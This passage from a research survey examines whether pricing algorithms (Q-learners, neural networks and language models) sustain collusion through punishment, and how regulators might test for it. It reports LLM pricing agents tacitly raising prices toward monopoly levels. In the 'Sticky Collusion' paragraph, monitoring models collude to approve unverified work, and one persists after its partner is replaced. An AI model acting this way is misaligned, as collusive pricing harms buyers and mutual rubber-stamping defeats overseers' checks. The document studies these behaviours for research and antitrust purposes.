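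The replication should also record how the optimal plan changes the rival's price. If the plan gains by undercutting the rival despite a mild price war, deterrence is weak, but if it gains by getting the rival to charge 1.97, the rival's table is badly trained. Calculating the gain against shuffled versions of the same tables would show how much of it comes from irregular entries alone.

### Which departures need deterring

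Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the scheme deters only a deviation that no optimizer would choose. That is a serious objection if the question is whether the pair is in equilibrium or whether a firm could profit by replacing its program with a better one.

The programs in the experiment are not optimizers, though, and the deviations they still try late in training are single cuts. As Courthoud points out, an agent that rarely explores almost never does so in two consecutive periods. It therefore learns what a single cut earns against its rival's current policy, but very little about longer plans.

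Exploring this way would produce policies that are hard to improve with a one-step change on path but can still be improved with a longer plan, as the one-step reading of the Q-loss implies. The response to a single price cut may therefore help keep prices high during learning, even though it would not stop an optimizer from deviating. Agents often try single cuts and usually lose money on them, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's view that the agents never try deviating is plausible only for the profitable plans.

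### Retraining one agent

Courthoud proposed a version of the test that requires no Bellman equation. After two Q-learners have settled, the experimenter freezes one agent's strategy and resets the other's exploration rate to 1. The reset agent then learns again, moving from random pricing to greedy play. Because its rival no longer changes, it faces a fixed environment, where a lone Q-learner is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy provided that it explores enough.

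In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent found a more profitable rule both when the agents could see each other's past prices and when each could see only its own. As a placebo test, Courthoud retrained an agent against a rival that always charged the one-shot competitive price. The agent kept charging the competitive price and earned no more than before. Courthoud plots the profits but doesn't give an average percentage gain, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with 17.5 percent.

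Any improvement the agent finds through retraining is a lower bound on the best-response gain, because the agent may miss the optimal plan. Finding an improvement therefore proves that a better plan exists, but finding none is only weaker evidence that no better plan exists, since the agent may not have explored enough.

Courthoud treats exploitability as a sign of collusion, but this works only when collusion is imperfect. Two win-stay, lose-shift sellers in the two-price game keep prices at the monopoly level, and each is playing a best reply to the other, so retraining one of them would reveal no better plan, just as in the placebo test. A seller that charges a high price out of ignorance and never responds to a cut would be easy to exploit. Used alone, the test would flag this seller, which cannot punish, and clear the pair that punishes perfectly. An investigator therefore has to consider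 the price level too. When the price is high, finding no gain from retraining suggests that deterrence is effective, while a large gain suggests that it is not.

The test is also impractical in a live market, as Courthoud acknowledges. Retraining costs the firm money, and every competitor would have to stop learning while it retrains. A variant that uses recorded data belongs with the methods in "Testing from outside".

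### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

If most pairs are not in equilibrium, we need another explanation for why they stay where they are. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others would actually do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it only has to be a best reply to what the player *believes* they would do, and those beliefs only have to be right about what the player observes in settled play.

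Seller 1 in the three-price game fits this description if it believes that seller 2 would charge L after both had charged M. Staying at H is then its best plan. The belief is false, but seller 1 never corrects it because the two sellers never both charge M.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer this as an interpretation rather than a theorem. Q-learners have no explicit beliefs about their rivals, only estimates of their own future profit. The interpretation holds only if those estimates are accurate on the settled path and too low for the first step of the profitable plan. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the trained tables, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published, with the true values from the Bellman equation.

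The concept is compatible with punishment. Seller 1 would be right to expect a price war after a single cut, and that expectation helps keep it at H. It is wrong only about what would happen if it kept charging M.

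## Whether cooperation survives a new partner

The best-response gain describes an agent's options against the partner it trained with. The fourth premise of the punishment argument, that each agent carries the rule itself, is about how the agent behaves with other partners. In the rematching test, researchers examine this premise by pairing agents from different training runs and checking whether prices stay high.

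If agents stop cooperating when they are paired with a new partner, their cooperation may have been only a convention of the original pair. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives an example that involves no punishment. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on a lever worth 1 point, but fail to coordinate with agents from other runs.

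How much a new partner matters depends on the game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that agents in one simple game lost 34.2 percent of their reward when paired with a partner from another training run. In two other games they lost nothing, presumably because those games required no coordination. Sellers that want to keep prices high must coordinate, at least on which price to charge.

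### Three rematching experiments

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners. They switched exploration off but let the programs keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, close to the 18.5 percent for their memoryless programs. They concluded that coordination is "almost completely pair-specific". The profit gain then rose again and settled somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

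This recovery doesn't show that the programs had kept a punishment rule. A program from a pair that charged 1.78 estimates its future profits at about 6.4, while earning competitive profits forever is worth only 4.46. With a new partner, it keeps earning less than it estimated, so it lowers its estimates and tries other prices. Asker and colleagues' programs, which also started with estimates that were too high, reached high prices this way without any memory. Calvano and colleagues found that programs with large starting values and no random exploration learned to collude almost perfectly.

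In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched learning off as well, so the programs could use only what they had already learned. They used the same demand formula with a grid of 20 prices. In training, the profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. With new partners, it fell to about zero on average and stayed there however long the frozen programs played. When the new partner also had a different cost, the profit gain fell less, by 72 percent on average, because the seller with the lower cost often still made high profits.

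Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn attribute the collapse of cooperation with a new partner to overfitting: each program has adapted too closely to the partner it trained with. For example, two pairs had settled on the same high price but behaved differently when prices departed from it. When the researchers combined one seller from each pair, the new pair could end up at several outcomes, none of which was the price both sellers had charged before.

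Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on the 15-price grid with 2,000 random matchings, averaging the long-run price over all 225 starting states. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4 percent of the matchings the price was below the competitive level. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53. If both sellers charge that price, their profit gain is about 0.22, which agrees well with the first drop that Calvano and colleagues saw. Matching agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price barely changed the index, which was 0.138.

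Each agent brings to a new pairing a tendency to charge low prices after unfamiliar ones. Strangers charge 1.53 on average, whereas they would charge about 1.70 if the off-path entries in their tables were random. The 1.53 average is also about what agents charge after a forced deviation in their original pair. This contradicts Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's conclusion that nothing survives outside the original pair. As with overshooting, the tendency could come from punishment or simply from early training.

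### When two punishers are strangers

Agreeing on the high price is not enough for two punishing sellers to cooperate, because they also need to agree on how a price war ends. Consider two pairs that both hold 1.93 on the 15-price grid:

- In pair A, the sellers respond to any unexpected prices with the price-war rule from "Memory and discounting": 1.47, then 1.54, then 1.93 again.
- In pair B, they respond by charging 1.51 for one period, and then return to 1.93.

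Pair B's rule, like pair A's, is an equilibrium from all 225 states at δ = 0.95 and always leads back to 1.93.

Suppose an experimenter matches a seller from pair A with one from pair B. If both start at 1.93, they stay there. From any of the other 224 states, seller A ends up charging 1.47 and seller B 1.51. Seller A leaves 1.47 only after both have charged 1.47, and seller B leaves 1.51 only after both have charged 1.51, so the price war never ends. Averaged over all starting states, the collusion index is about 0.03, compared with about 1 in the original pairs.

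Two sellers that punish perfectly can therefore do worse in the rematching test than the trained agents did, even when they had settled on the same price. The collapse shows that the rematched agents' rules are incompatible, but the agents may still have used punishment in their original pairs.

A more direct test would match agents from different pairs that had settled on the same constant price, start them at that price and force one to cut. Both agents would hold the price until the cut, since each had learned to charge it in that state. The experimenter could then check whether the new partner's response made the cut unprofitable, even if the two never returned to the original price.

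### Agents that see only their own price

Cooperation did transfer in one version of Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn's experiment. They let each program see its own last price but not its rival's, which reduced the number of states from 400 to 20. Prices in training were high only in some markets, mainly those with higher costs. But whatever the programs earned in training, they earned almost exactly the same with new partners. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* concludes that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating on algorithm design, even if each firm trained its program separately.

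Much of this transfer follows from the design. A frozen program that sees only its own last price will go through the same sequence of prices with any partner, because nothing the partner does can affect it. For the same reason, it cannot punish a rival for undercutting it, however long the undercutting lasts. It can only punish itself, as in the schemes Courthoud found. Its high prices therefore carry over to new partners without any rule that deters rivals.

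*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports the same contrast within one experiment. Four agents traded in a version of the standard market with 33 prices. Each had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table effectively set the price. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, and others changed partners at random. Arslan and colleagues then froze the agents that had kept one partner and swapped their partners. The profit gain fell by 0.33 if agents could see their rivals' prices and by 0.02 if they could not.

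They then tested whether the loss came from adapting to one particular partner. They trained some plain Q-learning agents with one partner and others with several, then matched both groups with agents they had never met. The agents trained with one partner lost 0.28, and those trained with several lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the loss in a rematching test may therefore come from meeting any new partner, not from having adapted to the old one.

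Keeping the same partner during training also raised the average profit gain by 0.27. The increase was about as large when rivals' prices were hidden and no agent could punish another. A pair's profits can therefore depend on staying together even if neither agent uses threats.

### Scripted opponents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also had their agents play against hand-written rules, including grim trigger. They reasoned that an agent with a working model of its opponent should play differently against grim trigger than against a seller that always charges the competitive price.

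The comparison is meaningful only if both sellers start at the cooperative price. If the starting state were random, a grim-trigger opponent would nearly always treat the agent's starting price as a defection and charge the competitive price from the first period. The two opponents would then behave identically, and the agent would respond to both in the same way, whatever it had learned.

When play started from cooperation, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) undercut grim trigger within four periods. This set off its permanent punishment, and the agents never cooperated again. In the small population trained with the original stopping rule, four of the five agents tested did the same.

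These agents clearly do not accept a stranger's offer to cooperate. But the test measures whether an agent yields to a threat, while the fourth premise is about whether it makes one. A frozen agent also cannot learn about a threat it has never encountered. The starting price may have been unfamiliar too. A grim-trigger agent trained at 1.78 would treat a start at 1.93 as a deviation and immediately charge a low price, so it would count among the 77 percent.

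Against nine scripted opponents, the agents' average collusion index was 0.155. It ranged from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The agents' prices rose only from 1.53 to 1.57 between these two cases, although the most profitable reply to a constant monopoly price is about 1.66. The agents therefore neither cooperated with the high-priced seller nor fully exploited it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a frozen Q-learner did little better with a language model as its partner, and prices ended about 2 percent above the competitive level.

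Training with more varied partners might produce a rule that works better with new ones. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed rules. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. The neural-network agents could use the whole history of a game to work out what kind of partner they had, which a table with one period of memory cannot do.

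### Choosing a program as a game

A firm that expects to meet a stranger can choose which trained program to use and how quickly it should adapt. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, treat this choice as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard market and sorted the resulting policies by how much they earned with their training partner and how much they earned against an opponent that played its best reply to them. They used three groups:

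- *Less colluding* policies earned little with their partners but were fairly hard to exploit.
- *Colluding* policies earned a lot with their partners but little against a best-replying opponent.
- *Robustly colluding* policies earned a lot against both.

Each firm picks a learning rate and either a group of policies or a random table. The computer draws a policy from that group, matches it with a policy from a different training run, and lets both keep learning for 10,000 periods, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues use the average profits as the payoffs of the meta-game and look for its Nash equilibria.

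When both firms have a unit cost of 1, cooperation can be a rational outcome. In one equilibrium, both firms choose a colluding policy with a high learning rate of 0.5, and the profit gain reaches about 70 percent. In another, the firms randomize over colluding and robustly colluding policies, and the profit gain reaches about 50 percent. The programs don't cooperate from the start. Luo and colleagues checked this on 12 trained pairs by matching policies at random without further learning. Most of the matched policies earned less than the competitive profit over the first 100 periods. The firms accept this early loss because the programs can learn to cooperate again.

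Cooperation becomes less attractive when there is less time to recover. With 3,000 periods, firms mostly choose robustly colluding policies that barely adapt. Two such sellers earn about 0.24 per period, slightly above the competitive 0.223. Luo and colleagues also varied the programs' starting estimates, rescaling their tables to make them more or less optimistic about future profit. When firms could choose either kind, they chose only the more pessimistic programs in equilibrium, and profits were lower. This supports the idea that high estimates help rematched programs recover.

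The robustly colluding group is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise. In a version with four prices, some of these policies kept prices high even against an opponent that played its best reply. Such a policy must make cooperating more profitable than undercutting, and it does so without its training partner. An opponent still has to know the policy, or learn about it, before it can play its best reply. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among the trained pairs, but a threat can deter without being credible, as tit-for-tat does in the two-price game.

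Unequal costs removed most of the cooperation. When the firms' costs were 1 and 0.8, the low-cost firm mostly chose a less collusive policy and the high-cost firm a robust one, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of 0.76 even when one seller's cost was half the other's. However, their programs trained together with identical settings, and neither firm could switch to a more aggressive program.

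All of these equilibria assume that each firm chooses from about ten options and knows the other's cost. A firm that could compute its best reply to the rival's program might find something more profitable than any of those options, especially against the policies in the colluding group, which Luo and colleagues selected partly because they are easy to exploit.

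## Neural networks and language models as players

Most experiments described so far used lookup tables. If a program with a table learns that 1.70 is a poor reply after both sellers charged 1.78, it learns nothing about replying with 1.66, or about what to do after 1.74. A neural network replaces the table with a formula containing thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula takes recent prices and produces either an estimate of the value of charging each possible price or a single price to charge. Adjusting the weights after one experience changes the output in every state, usually most in states similar to the one just experienced.

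A network doesn't have to visit every state, so it can learn from less experience. Its off-path behaviour changes too, because in an unvisited state it does roughly what it has learned to do in similar ones. Gradual responses are easier for a network to learn than abrupt ones like grim trigger, which switches from holding a price of 1.78 to charging the competitive price when the rival moves to 1.74.

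### Faster learning, doubtful deterrence

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick used neural networks to set prices in the standard experiment's market, with continuous prices instead of a grid. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains two networks for each seller. The critic estimates how profitable each price will be, and the actor learns a range of prices to draw from in each state. Training rewards the actor for profit and for keeping some randomness, so it can explore more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

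Frick trained 100 pairs of neural networks for 50,000 periods, about a twentieth of the number lookup tables need. At one price an hour, 50,000 periods would still take nearly six years. The profit gain averaged about 0.30, whereas lookup tables reached 0.85. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, with about one run in ten above 0.50.

Frick then froze the networks and forced one seller to make the most profitable one-period price cut. Counting each seller separately, the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. In those cases, both sellers priced low for one period and then raised their prices back up together, responding to each matching pair of low prices with slightly higher ones. In one pair of sellers that Frick mapped in full, prices recovered after small cuts, but after large cuts they settled near the competitive price instead. Of the unprofitable cuts, 83 percent remained unprofitable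 when Frick repeated them for five periods.

The 36 percent is weak evidence of learned deterrence, because the figure was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. A seller at the competitive price gains nothing by cutting, whether or not its rival would respond. Frick also reports that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, but low prices could explain that too. Two sellers with a profit gain of 0.30 charge about 1.56, and the best price cut raises a seller's profit by about 1 percent for one period. Averaged over Frick's 100 periods, the increase is about 0.01 percent, even if the rival never responds.

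Another algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), produced much higher prices without punishment. It reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, and Frick found that it priced high unconditionally.

### Measuring the response and weakening it

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the same values as a Q-learning table. Each network received a summary of the last eight periods that gave both sellers' price levels, whether the rival had been cutting, holding or raising its price, and for how long. It chose among six moves relative to the rival's current price, from a large cut to an increase of three grid steps. The sellers settled on an average price of 1.646, above the competitive price of 1.473.

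Lookup-table learners usually cut their prices after any disturbance, including a price increase. Banerjee's sellers instead moved their prices in the same direction as the rival's. When Banerjee held the rival's price two grid steps (0.157) higher for five periods, the other seller raised its own by 0.099. It lowered its price by 0.057 after a two-step cut and by 0.074 after a three-step cut.

Banerjee interprets this as punishing cuts and accommodating increases. However, a seller charging 1.646 that cared only about current profit would respond to the same two cuts by lowering its price by about 0.07 and 0.10, more than the trained sellers did. The set of moves also makes following more likely, because a seller that keeps choosing the same move automatically follows its rival.

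Banerjee's main measure of punishment is the continuation loss, the profit that an undercutter loses after the period of the cut. Two copies of the market start from the same history of high prices. In the first, both sellers are held at the high price. In the second, Banerjee forces one seller to cut by three grid steps and then lets both follow their learned policies. Because the first copy holds prices fixed, the loss includes any decline that would have happened without the cut, as well as the effect of ordinary re-optimizing. The forced cut is also so deep that, from a price of 1.646, it would reduce the seller's current profit from 0.288 to 0.276 even if the rival never responded. The test therefore gives little evidence about what keeps the sellers at that price.

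*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) uses a test with a similar weakness. The test counts a response as punitive if competitors lower their mark-ups, reduce the deviator's profit and later return to their old strategies, but sellers that merely re-optimize can do the first two. It also requires that the high prices be unsustainable when the agents are short-sighted, which is a helpful control.

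Banerjee proposes an order book to weaken punishment. Buyers commit part of their demand for several periods at a price well below recent ones, and a seller willing to supply at that price wins the committed demand. In one example, buyers commit half of all demand at 1.56, and each unit costs the seller 1. A punished seller that would have earned 0.20 per period can take the order and earn half of that plus half of the 0.56 margin, or 0.38.

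Networks trained with the order book in place charged 6.2 percent above the competitive price instead of 11.8 percent, which closed 47 percent of the gap. The forced price cut, previously unprofitable, became profitable. This doesn't prove that punishment had kept prices high, because committed demand also rewards an undercutter that nobody punishes. By the same formula, a seller earning 0.29 in the open market would earn about 0.43. A regulator could therefore use an order book without knowing why prices were high.

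### Markets with a last day

Airline seats and hotel rooms lose their value on a fixed date. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated two airlines that each sell a limited stock of seats over 20 periods, after which a new flight goes on sale.

In theory, the threat of punishment should not keep prices high in such a market. Neither seller can punish a price cut made in period 20, the last period, so both should price competitively then. If they will do that whatever happens in period 19, a price cut in period 19 would also go unpunished. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

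Memory across flights could prevent this. If the same airlines compete on the route every day and remember the previous flight, a price cut in the last period of one flight can lead to low prices at the start of the next. In the two-price game, ignoring stock limits, the cut gains 0.030 and one period of low prices costs 0.115. The threat of low prices would be enough to deter the cut if the airline also counts profit from the next flight when choosing its prices.

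Friedrich and colleagues' agents met neither condition, since they kept no record of earlier flights and each maximized its profit from the current one. Prices still rose above the competitive level. On a profit scale from 0 to 1, PPO agents averaged 0.43 and deep Q-networks 0.23. The deep Q-networks raised prices together early in the flight and undercut each other near the end, so they had learned only the last steps of the unravelling argument. Longer selling periods led to more collusion.

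When Friedrich and colleagues forced one deep Q-network to cut its price, the rival reacted only slightly. The deviator broke even over the flight, and the rival lost 0.2 percent. Friedrich and colleagues describe the strategy as reliant on rewards and punishments, because the learned policies call for lower prices after a rival's cut. But this response deterred the cut only weakly, since the deviator lost nothing by making it.

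The networks' weights carry over from one flight to the next and change with training, so undercutting on one flight can alter how the rival prices later ones. Neither agent learns to account for this, because each update uses only the current flight's profit.

### Learning about the other's learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) added this kind of effect to the learning rule. They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a policy gives the probability of cooperating in each state. An ordinary gradient learner shifts these probabilities to raise its own reward against the other's current policy. Two such learners with random starting policies usually end up defecting. At first neither policy rewards cooperation much, so defecting brings more reward, and neither learner's updates account for how the other will change in response.

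Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. The ordinary learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent, named after the paper's title, tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂).

Δθ₂ is agent 2's next learning step, and η is its size. This step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it. If agent 1 cooperates mainly after agent 2 has cooperated, agent 2 gets more reward by cooperating more, so its next learning step makes it more cooperative.

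Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. But this isn't evidence that independent learners discover punishment, because a LOLA agent must know the other agent's policy or estimate it from behaviour. *COLA* (2022) also points out that each LOLA agent assumes the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA.

Later work found other routes to cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) shows that differences in learning speed within a population of gradient learners can decide whether it ends in unconditional defection or nearly optimal cooperation. Weis and colleagues found that agents cooperated after training with varied partners, and traced this cooperation to extortion. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, and a partner can exploit an adaptive agent by making cooperation that agent's best reply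 while keeping most of the benefit. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Agents that were told what kind of partner they faced did not have to work it out during the game, and they ended up defecting.

### Language models that arrive already trained

Language models learn from text before they enter a market, so they don't need a million periods of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models to maximize long-run profit in a two-seller pricing game, without mentioning collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Two harmless-looking versions of the instructions led to different prices, and one brought profits close to the monopoly level.

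Fish and colleagues inferred punishment from ordinary play, without forcing any price cuts. In their regression, the models charged less for several periods after a rival had charged less. But Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same kind of relationship in a model that had no reason to punish because it was told to care only about current profit. Fish and colleagues also replaced a model's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, and its prices rose substantially. Concern about price wars can therefore keep a model's prices high, but this doesn't show that its rival would start one.

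In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. When all four sellers used the same model, the average profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, whose prices drifted above the monopoly level. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, while those with one seller of each kind reached only 0.02. Mixing models therefore had no consistent effect on collusion.

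Lee mainly measured outcomes but also recorded how sellers reacted when a rival happened to undercut them. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices after about half of new undercuts. Later, Gemini sellers did so after only 22 percent and Claude sellers after 18 percent, so retaliation probably did little to keep their prices high. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

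Keppo and colleagues found that plainly asking language models not to collude also affects the prices they set, an intervention that has no equivalent in Q-learning.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined what happens when one of two colluding models is replaced. The models checked each other's work under a reward that favoured approval, and they came to approve work without the evidence the rules required. Cahyono then stopped the reward and replaced one model with a fresh one. Joint rule-breaking ended because the newcomer followed the rules, but the remaining model usually went on approving unverified work. Erasing both models' memories ended the behaviour. The remaining model's persistence differs from the behaviour of Q-learners, which mostly lose their high prices when they change partners. Cahyono measured only whether the models broke the rule, not whether either would punish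 the other for refusing to break it.

### The same price with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu did test for punishment directly. They copied a running market, including the random draws still to come, and forced one seller to cut its price in only one of the copies. The rival's response is the difference between its prices in the two copies. A seller that maximizes only current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, so they count a response as punishment only if it is stronger than that and the cut is not profitable.

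They also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. The model played market sessions in groups, and training made choices more likely if they earned more than the group's average. Some models trained against copies of themselves. Others faced a scripted rival that either copied their last price (tit-for-tat) or undercut the monopoly price about half the time unless a costly price war deterred it. The table shows how trained Qwen models behaved when paired with their own copies, and it also covers two other kinds of seller. Each Qwen row comes from a single training run.

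| Sellers | Collusion index | Response per unit of price cut | Did the cut pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning with lookup tables | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen trained against its own copy | 0.06 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Qwen trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen trained against the undercutter | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions only | 1.23 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

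The pair trained against tit-for-tat and the pair trained against the undercutter charged the same prices, about twice the unit cost, and earned almost the same profits. Only the pair trained against the undercutter responded to a price cut. Tit-for-tat never undercuts first, so a model trained against it learns to avoid punishment but never has an occasion to punish.

Matching the undercutter's price cut was immediately profitable because the undercutter soon returned to the monopoly price. The model therefore learned to match cuts for its own short-term profit, and this happened to deter undercutting when the model played against a copy of itself. Tran and Yu count this as enforcement regardless of what produced the rule, but a definition that requires the response to serve deterrence might exclude it. The deterrence appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent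 were profitable even when the rival matched them.

A price war would have deterred the undercutter and earned the model more than matching the cut did, but no language model learned to start one without help. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. When Tran and Yu made it start one in a tenth of its responses during training, it learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three it did so only in situations like those where it had been forced to. Lookup-table learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience.

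Of the nine pricing agents that received only instructions, GPT-5.2 was the only one that punished a rival's price cut. It fully matched a forced 10 percent cut, while a version told to consider only current profit did not. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate when Tran and Yu forced a rival to undercut them.

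## Testing from outside

In the experiments so far, researchers could freeze a program, force it to change its price or copy a whole market. A competition authority usually starts with much less access. Eschenbaum and Meylahn distinguish three levels of access, and the table shows what an investigator could do with each.

| Access | What an investigator can do | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
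| Market data only | Compare prices before and after a shock | Responses to departures that never happened |
| Querying or disturbing a running system | Ask for the price in a chosen state, or force a price cut | How the program learned its policy, and whether it will change |
| A copy of the trained policy and its training code | Compute best replies, and retrain with features changed | How the real rivals and buyers would behave |

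### Market data only

Suppose an authority watches two sellers in the standard logit market charge 1.78 for a year. If both use grim trigger and the threat of punishment works perfectly, neither seller undercuts, so the record contains no price war. The record would look the same if the sellers had never discovered undercutting, or if they were competing honestly with a unit cost of about 1.35 instead of 1, since 1.78 would then be the one-shot competitive price. These explanations differ only in how the sellers would respond if one of them departed from 1.78, which never happens while the authority is watching.

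Sellers that cannot observe each other's choices may start price wars even when nobody has cheated, so their responses appear in the data. But an unseen fall in demand can also lower prices, and Edgeworth cycles also include price wars.

A shock that affects only one seller is more useful. If one seller's costs fall and it cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.66, the authority can watch how the rival responds. But a large cut by the rival is not enough to identify punishment. The rival's costs may have fallen too, and even if they haven't, a rival that cares only about current profit would cut its price to about 1.55, nearly twice as large a cut as the first seller's.

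Tests based on entry have a similar problem, because ordinary competition also lowers prices when a new seller enters. In the logit market, Lee calculates that the competitive price falls from 1.47 with two sellers to 1.33 with four. Haucap, Heimeshoff and Siekmann (2016), in *Selling Gasoline as a By-Product*, treated the restricted opening hours of some German petrol stations as temporary entry. They found that nearby major-brand stations charged less while these stations were open, which ordinary competition could also explain.

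An authority could also look for changes in what sellers know about each other. If punishment keeps prices high, making rivals harder to monitor should weaken the punishment. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market where one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, and found that margins rose. They explain that a firm unable to see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own, which softens competition. A change in monitoring can therefore affect prices without affecting punishment.

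### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened when pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations there must report their price changes to a public authority in real time, but no public record shows which ones use the software. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two of the three fell within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, more than half of which appeared to adopt in the spring or summer of 2017.

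Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, because a brand's decision to support the software should not depend on conditions at a single station.

When both stations in a two-station postcode adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 percent, starting about a year later. When only one adopted, the average margin in the postcode did not change. Margins also did not change significantly at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that better tracking of costs and demand was not the main cause.

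Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise a later version of their study that used four markers, including responses to oil prices and local weather. It classified about 20 percent of stations as adopters. Margins were almost 40 percent higher in two- and three-station markets where every station had adopted than in those where none had. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) likewise report that margins in these markets rise only when all the stations adopt.

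The result for joint adoption comes from few markets. In the 2021 sample, only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes had two adopters. The data end in December 2018, so for a pair that adopted in mid-2017, they cover only about six months of prices after the rise began.

Assad and colleagues also found that when both stations had adopted pricing programs, each was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut. Their responses to price increases did not change. The researchers conclude that the programs learned that undercutting would not be profitable. But Clark and Ershov acknowledge that price matching could produce the same pattern, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. Assad and colleagues used response speed as one marker of adoption, so some of the quicker responses may come from how they identified adopters.

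The year's delay doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish, since they would need time to learn either way. The need for two adopters doesn't show this either, since Bichler and colleagues' UCB programs, which cannot punish, also kept prices high only when every seller used the same version.

A common supplier is another possible cause. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two stations with the same supplier might price alike because of the program's design or because the supplier pools their data. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to measure how often competitors share a program. The German study is good evidence that joint adoption weakened competition, but it cannot show whether punishment was the cause.

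### Auditing one seller's records

An authority may be able to obtain the records that a seller's program keeps. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose using them to check whether the seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals actually charged. They measure the shortfall by *calibrated regret*:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

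Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have earned from price p in that round, with its rivals' prices held fixed. The rule σ can replace one or more prices with others. For example, it might change every 1.78 to 1.60 and leave all other prices alone. Regret is the average gain per round from the best such rule.

Comparing the seller's profit with what a single fixed price would have earned would be too lenient. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both sellers' goods. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, but the seller could have gained by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66.

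The records show profits only for the prices the seller charged, so the program must also log the probability of choosing each price. If the program chose a price with probability 1/50, the audit multiplies the sales from that round by 50 to make up for the rounds in which the program chose another price. The auditor does not know the seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the lowest regret.

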